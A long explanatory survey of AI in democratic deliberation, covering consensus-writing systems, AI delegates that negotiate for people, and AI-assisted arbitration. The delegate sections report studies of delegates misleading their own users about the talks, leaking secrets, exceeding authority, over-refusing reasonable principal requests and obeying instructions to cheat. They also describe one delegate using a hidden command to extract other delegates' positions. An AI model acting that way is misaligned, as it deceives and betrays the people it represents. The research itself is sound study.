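Tessler and colleagues ran their experiments with 5,734 adults in the UK, mostly recruited through an online platform. To compare the system with people, they formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. The mediators were not professionals, but they had some training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Length helped the machine's statements, which ran to about 126 words against the mediators' 105, but members still agreed with them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for it. The human mediators had no round of criticism, so the 56% figure applies only to first drafts.

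Another 155 people who had not taken part judged the statements. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. They saw no significant difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions, or in whether the minority view was included, although the paper's summary lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages.

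After the system revised the statement using members' criticisms, they preferred it to the first version between 64% and 68% of the time. People may favour a text simply because they have worked on it, so the researchers had another 245 people write criticisms and then rank new statements, some of which the system had produced without seeing the criticisms. The statements that drew on the criticisms still ranked higher.

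Groups also became less divided. The researchers scored agreement by subtracting the percentage of people in the smaller camp from the percentage in the larger, so a group that splits four to one scores 80 minus 20, or 60 points. After the process, this score was about eight points higher on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change in 75 other groups, where people only read and rated each other's opinions.

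Reading other people's views therefore does not explain the effect. The AI may not have been essential either, because groups also converged when they preferred the human mediator's statement. Perhaps any statement that people like can have this effect. Participants reported no change of view in 60% of rounds, though some may have changed their views without realizing it.

The results for minorities are more mixed than the paper's discussion of avoiding a "tyranny of the majority" suggests. The researchers used a program that converts text into numbers to place each opinion and statement on a scale from disagreement to agreement. On average, 29% of a group held the minority position. The first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, matching that share, and the statements revised after criticism gave them 0.36, somewhat more than their numbers alone would justify. Yet people's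 opinions more often shifted toward the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

Tessler and colleagues repeated the process with 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, class and region. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, a 2026 review, mistakenly describes all 5,734 participants as a representative sample. The 200 met online once a week for three weeks in spring 2023 and discussed nine questions, without the expert testimony that a real citizens' assembly would hear. The share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and the share who wanted easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change.

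When many separate groups move in the same direction, the software may be pushing them. The researchers therefore tested whether groups moved further towards a position when the statements leaned that way, and found no significant relationship (p = 0.15). This is reassuring, but such a test can miss a small effect. It also measures only how much a statement agrees or disagrees with a position, and a statement in the middle could still present one side's reasons more persuasively.

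### Later tests and uses

Researchers can save a lot of money by testing such systems on simulated people, as Blair and Larson did. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) gives a reason to distrust the results. Shao took 100 human groups that had discussed a Wason problem, a logic puzzle about how to test a rule, and had language models repeat the discussions, each model starting from one participant's initial answer. In the two comparisons that best allowed for differences in how people and models take part, the models reached full consensus more often than the human groups, by about 34 percentage points in chat mode and 44 in reasoning mode. Their consensus also did not indicate whether the group had the right answer. The gap may be different for political questions, but if it is similarly large, a developer who tests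 a consensus tool on simulated citizens will think it works far better than it does.

Simpler tools have been used more with the public. Revel and Pénigaud report that policy-makers around the world have used Pol.is and Remesh, platforms on which people rate each other's views. Tessler, Evans and colleagues cite a study of Stanford University's online discussion platform, in which participants rated discussions run by software about as highly as those run by people. They also cite early evidence that a tool similar to the Habermas Machine in spirit can improve Community Notes, the fact-checks that users write on the social network X.

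Public opinion may be less favorable than these results suggest. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) contrasts them with a survey of 1,850 people in Germany on how useful AI would be for six tasks in deliberation. However, the survey did not test any AI-written text, so it provides little evidence of how people would react to a good statement after reading it.

### Fishkin's trilemma

The political scientist James Fishkin argues that democratic institutions have trouble achieving political equality, mass participation and serious deliberation at once. An election gives everyone an equal vote, but voters may not have thought about the question. An online forum lets many people discuss it, but organised groups can dominate the discussion. A citizens' assembly gives its members time to think and an equal say, but it includes only a small sample of the public.

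Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest that AI mediation could ease this conflict. A human mediator cannot combine a thousand opinions, but a language model might, since the amount of text that leading models can take in at once grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2024. The system also gives every member's predicted ranking equal weight in the simulated election, however confident or well connected the member is. Software could also improve the discussion by supplying vetted facts or helping people put their arguments into words. The designers have tested the system only on groups of up to five.

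They worry that with a thousand people, a system built to win endorsement might produce something short and bland, and that nobody could easily check whether it had invented some of the opinions. They propose working in stages: a hundred virtual tables of ten residents would each agree on a statement, each cluster of ten tables would combine its statements into one, and a last round would combine the ten results. People could inspect the text at each stage.

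A drawback of working in stages is that the result can depend on who sits at which table. If every stage followed its majority, 216 of the 1,000 residents could determine the final statement, with six at each of six tables in each of six clusters. The Habermas Machine gives minorities some weight, which would reduce this effect, but a view held by one person at every table could still shrink to a clause in the first round and disappear in the second.

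Equality has a similar weak point, because people have less influence when the system predicts their votes wrongly. Tessler, Evans and colleagues note that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions. That would help, but it adds work for participants, who already have to read, write and come back for each round. *Habermolt* identifies this work as the real limit on participation, since faster software doesn't reduce it.

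The tested system helps least with deliberation. It doesn't check facts, so if all five group members believe something false, the statement may well repeat it.

### Should a discussion aim at agreement?

Many of the system's critics accept its results but dispute its goal. According to a commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, the results are statistically sound but the view of deliberation is too simple. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), agrees that AI can help people deliberate, but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and how morally inclusive it is. Zaghouani, in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), interprets Volpe as saying that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus.

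Palomo Hernández reads Habermas as saying that people who argue in good faith must be open to agreeing, because otherwise they are only trying to get their way. On this reading, a proper discussion requires that openness but can still end without agreement. Two camps that come away knowing exactly why they disagree may have deliberated well, but the outcome would count as a failure for a system whose purpose is to produce agreement.

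Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* adds that the designers built the system to move people towards agreement and then treated convergence as proof that it had worked. This is only partly right. The team trained the models to write statements that people would endorse, so high endorsement is to be expected. But it did not train them to change anyone's opinion, and the fall in division was a separate finding. No experiment of this kind could settle whether less division is an improvement.

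The designers reply that common ground does not require everyone to hold the same view. A statement can include what the group agrees and disagrees on, which gives the group an agenda for its next discussion. Tessler and colleagues add that members may endorse a statement as a fair account of their remaining disagreement.

In principle, this answers the claim that the process can't end in disagreement. In practice, the training may still discourage statements that report disagreement, because a candidate wins by ranking well with as many members as possible. Suppose a group of landlords and tenants must choose between "Rents should be fair to everyone" and "Tenants want a cap, and landlords say a cap would make them sell." The second is far more useful to a council, but the first may well win. That would be the group equivalent of the short-cut resolution that Wei and colleagues describe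 in mediation.

### The charge of depoliticisation

Zaghouani also reports Oleart and Palomo Hernández's argument that such tools depoliticise public life. They object to technosolutionism, the belief that social problems have technical fixes. On this view, the software treats a conflict between groups with opposed interests as a problem of finding the right words and excludes the organisations that normally fight such conflicts.

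According to Palomo Hernández's paper, participants write an opinion, rank some statements, write a criticism and then rank more statements. Nobody has to defend a view to another member or answer an objection. Parties, trade unions and campaign groups take no part. A language model generated the questions from the designers' examples, and the designers removed any questions that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. One example question was whether to "further increase" corporate taxes, which can suggest that they have already gone up a lot. Palomo Hernández adds that Google has an interest in publicising a wholesome use of AI, since people who worry less about the technology will demand less regulation.

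Some of this applies more to the experiments than to the tool, since a group could choose its own questions, as Palomo Hernández concedes. The designers defend the privacy of the process because it lets people say what they think without worrying how it looks, and it keeps anyone from dominating the discussion. In surveys after the sessions, participants mostly felt they had influenced the result, and almost none felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

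But Tessler, Evans and colleagues also admit that people who never meet are less likely to develop trust and empathy, which could matter when they have to carry out a policy together. A lack of trust and empathy would matter more to neighbours who share a well than to 200 strangers discussing Brexit.

The designers' most important reply is that the statement is a proposal people can amend or reject, and that the system should not make binding policy by itself. Revel and Pénigaud reach the same view from democratic theory. They argue that a people has no single will for a method to measure, only better and worse representations of one. A group can use such a statement as a guide, but should not treat it as a decision.

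That reply is sound as long as officials respect it. A mayor who wants to close a school can present a statement with 80% endorsement as the voice of the town, even if the designers never meant it to be used that way. Critics who call the tool depoliticising are partly worried about this use.

### What a better model could fix

A better language model could resolve the objections about quality. It could predict more accurately how people would rank the candidate statements, including people who write in unusual ways. It could also check facts, handle more opinions and offer a wider range of candidate statements.

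Other objections call for a different design, which people could build with existing models. Designers could let members answer each other before anyone drafts a statement, or put "we do not agree" on every ballot. According to *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, the Recursive Public project, which the think tank Chatham House ran with the Taiwanese civic group vTaiwan, started from the concern that too much emphasis on consensus hides differences. *Agora* (2026) describes a tool that has people practise finding consensus themselves, using AI characters based on interviews with real people. In a small randomised test with 44 students, those who used the full version wrote statements that better acknowledged different perspectives.

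Zaghouani proposes the most detailed redesign, though it is only a design so far. Each draft would include a line naming the conflicts that remain. Software would link every clause to the contributions behind it, then test each link by removing a contribution and regenerating the clause. If the clause came out the same, the contribution probably did not affect it. Members could challenge clauses that misrepresent them, normally up to three times per round, and more often if their view was under-represented. Nothing would be final until people had ratified it. This process would let dissenters see what happened to their objections, which the Habermas Machine does not.

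Whether a group should seek agreement at all depends on the conflict, and a better model or design cannot settle that question. Neighbours choosing between a playground and trees lose little by settling on a text that most of them like. Tenants facing eviction may do better to organise, and a statement that they and their landlord both endorse could weaken their case. A more capable model might increase that risk, because it would be better at finding wording that both sides can accept but interpret differently.

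## AI delegates that negotiate for absent people

The Habermas Machine does a mediator's work, but participants still have to write opinions, rank statements and come back for another round. An AI delegate does these tasks for the person it represents, its principal, though information can get lost at every step. The delegate finds out what its principal wants, turns the answers into notes or instructions, and negotiates with the other side. Then it either asks the principal to approve the result or commits to it immediately.

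Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market in which AI delegates traded on people's behalf. The company, which makes the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees to trade their belongings and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they would sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Delegates working from those answers then posted listings and haggled without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then swapped the actual goods, and one received the same model of snowboard that he already owned.

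A short interview may not tell an AI delegate everything relevant that its principal knows, such as whether a person shopping for a snowboard already has one. The delegate can also lose nuance when it passes on what the principal said. In a simulation in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the delegate told the other side it was non-negotiable. During the negotiation, the delegate may reveal too much, such as the principal's reservation value. Afterward, an absent principal has only the delegate's account of what happened.

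### Advising one side is different from acting for it

Kirill Dmitriev, an envoy of President Vladimir Putin, told a Moscow conference in November 2026 that AI helps him prepare for peace talks with Ukraine. RBC-Ukraine's *Putin's Team Admits Using AI to Prepare for Talks with Ukraine* (2026) quotes his example of asking how an agreement could better reflect Russia's position and answer its concerns. Dmitriev also has a chatbot rework a draft settlement, according to Furgalets's *Putin's Representative Admits Using AI in Work on Peace Agreements* (2026). He praised Russian models but did not name the one he uses.

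On this account the chatbot advises one side. It has no contact with Ukraine's negotiators and cannot offer or accept anything. Dmitriev knows things that he hasn't typed, and he can throw the draft away. A delegate would send the draft to Kyiv, read the reply and decide what to give up. If it misjudged how much Moscow cared about a clause, the other side might have the concession before anyone noticed. (Whether the deal would bind the principal is a separate legal question.)

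The chatbot isn't mediating either, since Dmitriev asked for a text that suits Russia better. Such a text might help the talks if it makes clearer what Russia cares about most, but it might also leave each side with a better-argued version of its original demands. The line between advising and acting can also blur, because an official who forwards a chatbot's text without reading it has effectively delegated to the chatbot.

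### Habermolt

*Habermolt* describes a public website where delegates deliberate for their users. By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 deliberations, with 2,404 opinions from 159 delegates.

Each delegate interviews its user and keeps a free-text memory of their views. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which it judges its memory sufficient. It then writes a short opinion in the user's name, though the user may not know the discussion exists. Users can also send a delegate to a particular deliberation, after it interviews them about the topic.

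The delegates also write the candidate statements, whereas in the Habermas Machine a central model writes them. Every delegate can read all the opinions, add a statement if it finds an important position missing, and rank the whole list. The platform picks the winner using the Schulze method. There are no rounds, so when a new statement arrives, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking and recalculates the winner. Each delegate can move the statement up or down the next time it runs.

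Jarrett and colleagues define a faithful delegate as one that leads the group to the same outcome as the person would have. The platform's designers cite this demanding definition, but testing it would require people to deliberate in person on the same questions. The designers instead measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were. On a scale where 1 means practically identical, similarity averaged 0.745 for opinions written from memory and 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is".

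Apparently, where the model lacked information about users, it produced its usual opinions. A longer memory did not make opinions more distinctive. Delegates that users hosted elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, produced opinions that were just as similar (0.747). However, only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who ask for an interview may already have more distinctive views.

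The designers also compared ten ways of producing a common statement. Two language models judged whether each method's statement fitted each delegate's profile and opinion better than a statement that a single model had written from all the opinions. Habermolt's own method won 62% of the clear verdicts from one judge and 93% from the other, the best result of the ten. Its statements scored only 2.2 and 1.5 on a five-point scale of how far a policymaker could act on them. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9 on that scale, but its results for representing people differed widely between the judges, at 26% and 87%. No user took part in the judging, so if a delegate had misunderstood its user, a statement could match the delegate's notes perfectly and the user could still reject it.

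Users can correct their delegate's memory, opinions and rankings at any time, and a weekly email shows them an action that may have misrepresented them. Of 91 users, 8 had revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied with their delegate's opinions or never checked them. Correcting the memory changes what the delegate writes in future but not the opinions it has already written, so a delegate that writes more leaves more errors uncorrected. Users also miss out on the arguments, which are meant to be much of the point of deliberating.

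### Does it help to ask the principal first?

Pan and colleagues compared two kinds of AI delegate in 11,200 simulated negotiations, using seven games and eight models. The first kind had a full written description of its user's preferences and agreed to deals on its own. The second had to ask a user, played by another model, what they wanted and get their consent before closing a deal. Delegates that consulted a user earned 13.7% more on average.

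The gain came from what users told their delegates. It disappeared when the user answered every question with a phrase such as "I'll leave it to you", and it was 7% when the user talked to the delegate only at the start. There was no significant gain in the two games where the parties had to divide several kinds of goods that they valued differently. Delegates held out longer over price when they had a user, but having one didn't help them find joint gains.

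Delegates that consulted a user also misled that user in 14.3% of negotiations, most often by misreporting the state of the talks. One delegate pushed its user to accept by claiming that the seller would not lower the price, which the seller had never said. The rate ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model. These falsehoods did not raise payouts, so they look more like errors than tactics.

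A principal's approval is a weak check if they see only the delegate's summary. The simulated users could not read the negotiation, but a real product could show the other side's latest offer directly from the record. That would let the principal catch a wrong figure, but it would not reveal a good trade that the delegate never explored.

### Keeping the principal's secrets

Chatbots learn to help whoever they are talking to, and a delegate spends much of its time talking to the other side. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) illustrates the problem with a used car sale. The owner is asking $15,000 but would take $12,000, and has told the delegate to keep the lower figure secret. A buyer asks for the lowest price, and the delegate answers $12,000. The buyer then threatens to leave unless the owner takes $11,500, and the delegate agrees and adds that the owner seems "pretty motivated".

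A delegate can keep all of its principal's secrets by refusing every request, but then it is useless. Li and Shi tested 13 models and found that nine failed their principals in fewer than 20% of cases. Three failed in more than half, mainly by refusing reasonable requests from the principal, such as to summarise the principal's own notes. Li and Shi's two remedies, a set of loyalty rules and extra training, each reduced one kind of failure but increased the other.

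*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measured how much delegates lose by revealing their principal's limit. The delegates negotiated over refunds, medical bills, deposits and similar matters against an opponent that followed fixed rules. If a delegate revealed the limit, the opponent offered exactly that amount and never changed its offer. A simple program written for the test captured 70% of the available gain, but the same program with an added sentence stating the limit captured none. At those rates, a tenant who would accept $400 of a deposit and could get at most $600 would receive $540 with the first version and $400 with the second.

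Seventeen open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, revealed the limit in 2% to 80% of cases, depending on the model. In 48% of the agreements they reached, the delegate broke at least one duty to the principal by giving away a secret, exceeding its authority or accepting terms worse than the limit. A company that counted only closed deals would miss these breaches. Results might be better in practice, because the test's opponent exploited every leaked limit, which today's models often fail to do, and Liu ran the models with little or no extended reasoning. However, Liu tried better instructions and a software guard on one model, and neither helped much.

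### What a stronger model is worth

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy and sell real products, from electronics to houses, with each model playing both roles. The baseline was the price reached when DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, bargained with itself. Weaker sellers facing DeepSeek-R1 got 7% to 14% less than the baseline, and weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so expensive property must dominate these figures.

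The researchers also gave buyers five different budgets. The lowest was below the seller's cost, so the right decision there was to walk away, but some delegates made a deal anyway. Across all five budgets, the models broke their limits at these rates:

| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
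| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |

These models are all old now, but the comparison still shows that bargaining well and keeping to a limit are different abilities, and that a principal needs a delegate with both. o3 was the best bargainer overall, yet it broke its budget more often than GPT-4o-mini.

Buyers with large budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford, and their discounts were up to nine percentage points smaller. Some revealed their budget and then paid more than the list price. On this evidence, a principal should tell a delegate to get a good price without telling it the budget.

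Anthropic found a similar gap among real people. Alongside the market whose deals counted, it ran parallel versions in which each employee had an even chance of being represented by the small Claude Haiku 4.5 or the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

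The employees did not notice that Haiku got them worse deals than Opus. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. The losses were small because these were colleagues trading cheap goods, but people who don't notice such losses have no reason to switch delegates.

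A delegate's instructions also affect its results. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people wrote instructions for delegates that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the delegates negotiated about 120,000 times. Friendly delegates reached more deals, while dominant ones got more out of each deal. The overall winner instructed their delegate to analyse both sides' interests and set a walk-away point before negotiating. That delegate reached agreement 81% of the time and ranked near the top for both the value it created and the share it kept. The delegate that claimed the most value used a hidden command to make other delegates reveal their positions.

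In Anthropic's market, by contrast, telling a delegate to bargain hard made no significant difference to prices. But the market was too small for a modest effect to be detected, and its participants only gave a few preferences in an interview, whereas Vaccaro's competitors wrote and refined whole strategies. People who know how to write such strategies may therefore have an advantage even if everyone has the same model.

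Delegates are also weak at finding joint gains. According to *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), they accurately infer what the other side wants, then concede it without getting anything they value in return. In the house extension example, the owner's delegate would work out that the builder cares about the starting date and concede it without asking for a lower price. People may also bargain harder against a machine. In the three-player games of *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players presented as AI earned £0.73 a round in mixed groups, while those presented as human earned £0.88. The gap remained when the AI was labelled as acting for a human.

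### Do people cheat more through a delegate?

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a simple test of honesty. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could profit by reporting sixes. Some reported for themselves, and others delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways:

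- When people reported for themselves, about 95% were honest.
- When they had to write a rule for each number, such as "if the roll is 2, report 2", about 75% asked for honest reports.
- When they chose example data for the machine to learn from, about 50% chose the honest set.
- When they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% set it fully to accuracy.

The results were almost the same in a second study, where people could choose whether to delegate. People have to spell out the lie when they write a false rule, but not when they turn a dial towards profit and the machine produces the lie.

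The result was milder when people gave instructions in ordinary language, as they do with most delegates today. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. In a second task, where participants declared earnings for a tax that went to the Red Cross, they told machines to declare 83% of their income and human agents to declare 85%.

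The bigger difference was that the AI agents obeyed more often. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, even though they lost money by refusing. Four language models carried out about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task. In the die task, a general reminder about fairness did little to stop the three newer models. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls worked best, but a developer can't write one for every possible lie. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may refuse more often.

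Other experiments are more reassuring about the people who delegate. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found that people were no less generous when someone had chosen to delegate to a language model than when the model took over at random. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) found more cooperation when players delegated in a game where a group must contribute enough to avert a shared loss. Neither result contradicts Köbis and colleagues, because generosity is different from honesty. For bargaining, the design of the controls probably matters most, since a slider marked "get me as much as possible" is more like the profit dial than like a conversation.

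### Bargaining over noise, fumes and ugly buildings

Suppose a bar would gain $500 by staying open late one night, and each of its 20 neighbours would put up with the noise for $15. The bar could pay them $300 and still be $200 better off. But finding and persuading 20 people would take more than $200 worth of somebody's time, so the deal never happens and the council bans or permits late opening for everyone. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people could settle such conflicts privately if bargaining were easy enough. Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI delegates could make it so.

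Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, imagines a delivery lorry whose planned route passes the home of a child with asthma. The family's delegate asks a high price for the diesel fumes, and the lorry's delegate either pays it or chooses another route. If a neighbour in labour has to reach a hospital, everyone's delegates drop their prices. Ten thousand residents could instantly form a coalition against a factory, which today might take months. *The Coasean Singularity?* also predicts that delegates will dramatically cut the cost of making deals. Obadia (2026) has designed a programme for the British research funder ARIA around delegates as "faithful representatives".

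Someone still has to decide who starts with which rights. If the neighbours have a right to quiet, the bar pays them at least $300, but if the bar has a right to make noise, it stays open and they get nothing. Krier accepts this and leaves the choice to law and democratic politics. He also accepts that a poor farmer may sell a right cheaply because he needs the cash, and that a state must enforce contracts and forbid catastrophic risks outright.

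Holdouts are a harder problem. Krier suggests that homeowners facing a developer each enter the lowest payment they would accept, and that software combine these into one take-it-or-leave-it price. He argues that each homeowner then does best by answering honestly, because exaggerating may prevent the deal and will not increase anyone's payment, but this is true only of people whose figure doesn't affect the price. Suppose ten households must all agree and all get the same amount. Nine would accept $1,000, the tenth would accept $4,000, and the developer would pay up to $5,000 each. The tenth household sets the price, so it could gain up to $1,000 by exaggerating. Like the bidders in the old blind-bidding systems, it has to guess how much it can ask for without losing the deal. Krier also proposes taxing people on the value they claim, which would make exaggeration expensive but would need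 a public authority to collect the tax.

The evidence from Habermolt weakens a more basic part of Krier's argument, which is that bargaining is better than regulation because only the people affected know how much a quiet street or clean air matters to them. Delegates working from memory seem to replace some of that knowledge with a model's general assumptions. If the family's delegate estimates what a typical parent would want for putting up with fumes, a planner could have made the same estimate.

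On inequality, Krier expects prices to fall until the rich have no better delegates than anyone else, as with phones, and suggests public vouchers until then. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that such remedies are unlikely to come easily, but that delegates could reduce the power that online platforms have over their users. Krier also relies on competition, expecting users to abandon bad delegates quickly, but Anthropic's employees could not tell which delegate had served them worse. Users could learn which delegates are worse from independent tests like Liu's, provided that somebody keeps testing new models and people read the results.

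Another objection, from a reader of Krier's essay, is that some of the effort of making a deal is useful. A neighbour who spends an evening at a council meeting shows that the noise really bothers them. If delegates can complain without any effort from residents, ten thousand complaints may be weak evidence of how many people are losing sleep. Requiring each delegate to stake some money would make complaints informative again, but it would deter poorer residents most.

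Krier expects adoption to begin with office thermostats, household chores and shared resources in apartment blocks. The case for delegates is strongest there because the people involved see the results every day. A flatmate will soon notice if their delegate has agreed to too much cleaning, but a family whose delegate accepted too little compensation for air pollution may not find out for years.

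## AI arbitrators and the rule against delegating judgment

Someone whose AI delegate strikes bad deals can replace it or insist on approving the next deal, but the loser of an arbitration has neither option. The loser usually cannot appeal, and a court will normally enforce the award even if it finds the arbitrator's reasoning weak. In return, the parties usually have a say in who arbitrates, and the law expects that person to decide the case personally. It is harder to tell whether the arbitrator has done so when software drafts the award.

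### How a case runs at the American Arbitration Association

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers arbitrations, opened its AI arbitrator in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes without live testimony, according to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025) reports that the association trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT* reports that the system runs on OpenAI's models and describes the screens that arbitrators click through.

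The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set a filing fee of $2,500. The other side then has ten business days to accept the AI process. If it refuses, the claimant gets the fee back, and a dispute that the parties had already agreed to bring to the association goes through ordinary arbitration. If it accepts, the case runs as follows:

1. The two sides take turns uploading arguments and documents, with ten business days for each turn.
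2. The software summarises the claims and evidence and builds a timeline. Both sides check the summaries and point out anything wrong or missing.
3. A human arbitrator, whom the software has picked from the association's roster, receives the summaries and the parties' comments. The arbitrator corrects the software's list of key issues, such as whether there was a valid contract.
4. The software analyses each issue, and the arbitrator comments on the analysis.
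5. The software drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites it, and signs the result.

The parties never see the analysis of the issues or the draft award. After the arbitrator signs, they can ask only for the correction of clerical, typographical or calculation errors.

This is the fourth of the five degrees of delegation, in which a system decides subject to human approval, although here the person approving is a professional who can rewrite everything. Under the association's rules, both parties consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision", but on its web page for the tool, *AI Arbitrator*, the association writes that the software "does not make case decisions on its own". Both descriptions can be true only if the human review is thorough.

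### Savings and use

The association claims that its tool resolves cases 20–25% faster and 35–45% more cheaply, but doesn't explain on its web page how it measured this. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (2025), which the association published three weeks before the launch, gave almost the same figures and attributed them to "early testing".

Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports the association's estimate that cases can take 30–45 days instead of 60–75. That is a cut of 40–50%, about twice the reduction in the first claim, so the two claims are inconsistent. Under the rules, a respondent's time to accept and the three main rounds of submissions can take 40 business days, or eight weeks, so a case can finish within 30 days of filing only if the parties make their submissions early.

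It is unclear how many cases the tool has decided. The association's web page lists several industry prizes but no number of cases. Its chief executive, Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, said requests had flooded in since the launch, according to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026). But a request may not lead to an award, and some requests may have come from people whose disputes did not qualify.

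By December 2026 the tool also handled commercial cases, but still only two-party cases decided on documents alone. In July, according to the association's *Release Notes*, the platform accepted only claims for money and did not offer binding arbitration in California. The association has also added a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding simulated decision to help it prepare for a settlement.

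### A late notice in Quebec

In a case that did not involve the association's tool, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award over AI-generated reasoning on 22 April 2026 (*Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*, 2026). The law firm Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes it as the first publicly reported annulment of this kind.

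Osman, a company that runs a residential care centre in Montreal, sought about C$1.2 million from the local health authority, saying it had not been paid for a period when beds were available but it had not yet admitted anyone. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. Under a national agreement, Osman or ARIHQ, the association representing such centres, then had 90 days to give written notice of a disagreement. ARIHQ gave notice in August 2024. An arbitrator heard both sides for half a day in July 2025 and dismissed the claim a month later because the notice was late.

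The arbitrator supported this conclusion with an article by a legal scholar, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award. Nobody could find the article, and the court decisions and the award did not exist. The reference numbers of the court decisions led to unrelated cases. The supposed award had a number similar to that of a real decision about an employee who had missed a 30-day deadline. That deadline came from Quebec's Labour Code, but the arbitrator had cited the award to support deadlines in contracts.

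Osman and ARIHQ first argued that the award was contrary to public policy because the 90-day deadline broke a rule in Quebec's Civil Code. The Code forbids people to agree on a limitation period (the time allowed for bringing a claim) other than the one set by law, which is three years for breach of contract.

Judge Martin Sheehan rejected the argument. A court may not decide the dispute again, and even a mistake about a mandatory law justifies annulment only if the result itself conflicts with fundamental principles. In any case, the deadline was for giving notice, not for bringing a claim, and Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar 120-day notice requirement for a building contractor. The arbitrator's conclusion was legally defensible, even though the sources cited for it were fictitious.

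The second argument succeeded. A Quebec court can annul an award if the arbitration did not follow the applicable procedure. The health authority objected that the use of AI is not among the grounds for annulment in Quebec's code. Sheehan agreed, but held that delegating the decision was a breach of procedure, for several reasons:

- Parties who choose an arbitrator, in this case from a list of ten, are entitled to expect that this person will decide.
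- Writing reasons is part of deciding, because people often find out that their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it.
- Arbitrators must keep their deliberations secret, so that the award reflects their opinion and nobody else's.
- People will lose confidence in arbitration if someone other than the arbitrator decides.

Sheehan also cited the maxim "he who decides must hear", meaning that a party gets a real hearing only if the person who hears the case also decides it. The claimants had dropped a separate complaint about their right to be heard, so the maxim served only to support the ban on delegation.

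The judge had no expert evidence that the arbitrator had used AI. He inferred it from the invented sources, which were the only authorities supporting the arbitrator's own reasoning. He concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to review the result.

The court annulled the award and told the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. Osman did not win the money it claimed, and the new arbitrator could dismiss the claim again because of the same deadline, although the judgment mentions another arbitrator who reached a different conclusion on that issue.

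### What the court forbade and what it allowed

The Quebec Superior Court allowed arbitrators to consult colleagues and to use clerks, research assistants, translators and help with citations. Sheehan saw nothing inherently wrong with using a reliable AI tool. An award can stand despite some misuse of AI, for instance if the use was minimal or concerned a less important point. A court must weigh how serious the breach was, whether it undermined the integrity of the proceedings and how far it affected the award.

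Arbitrators may not hand over the decision or let anyone else control the writing of the reasons. Mayer Brown summarises the ruling as allowing AI to assist with the decision but not to drive it.

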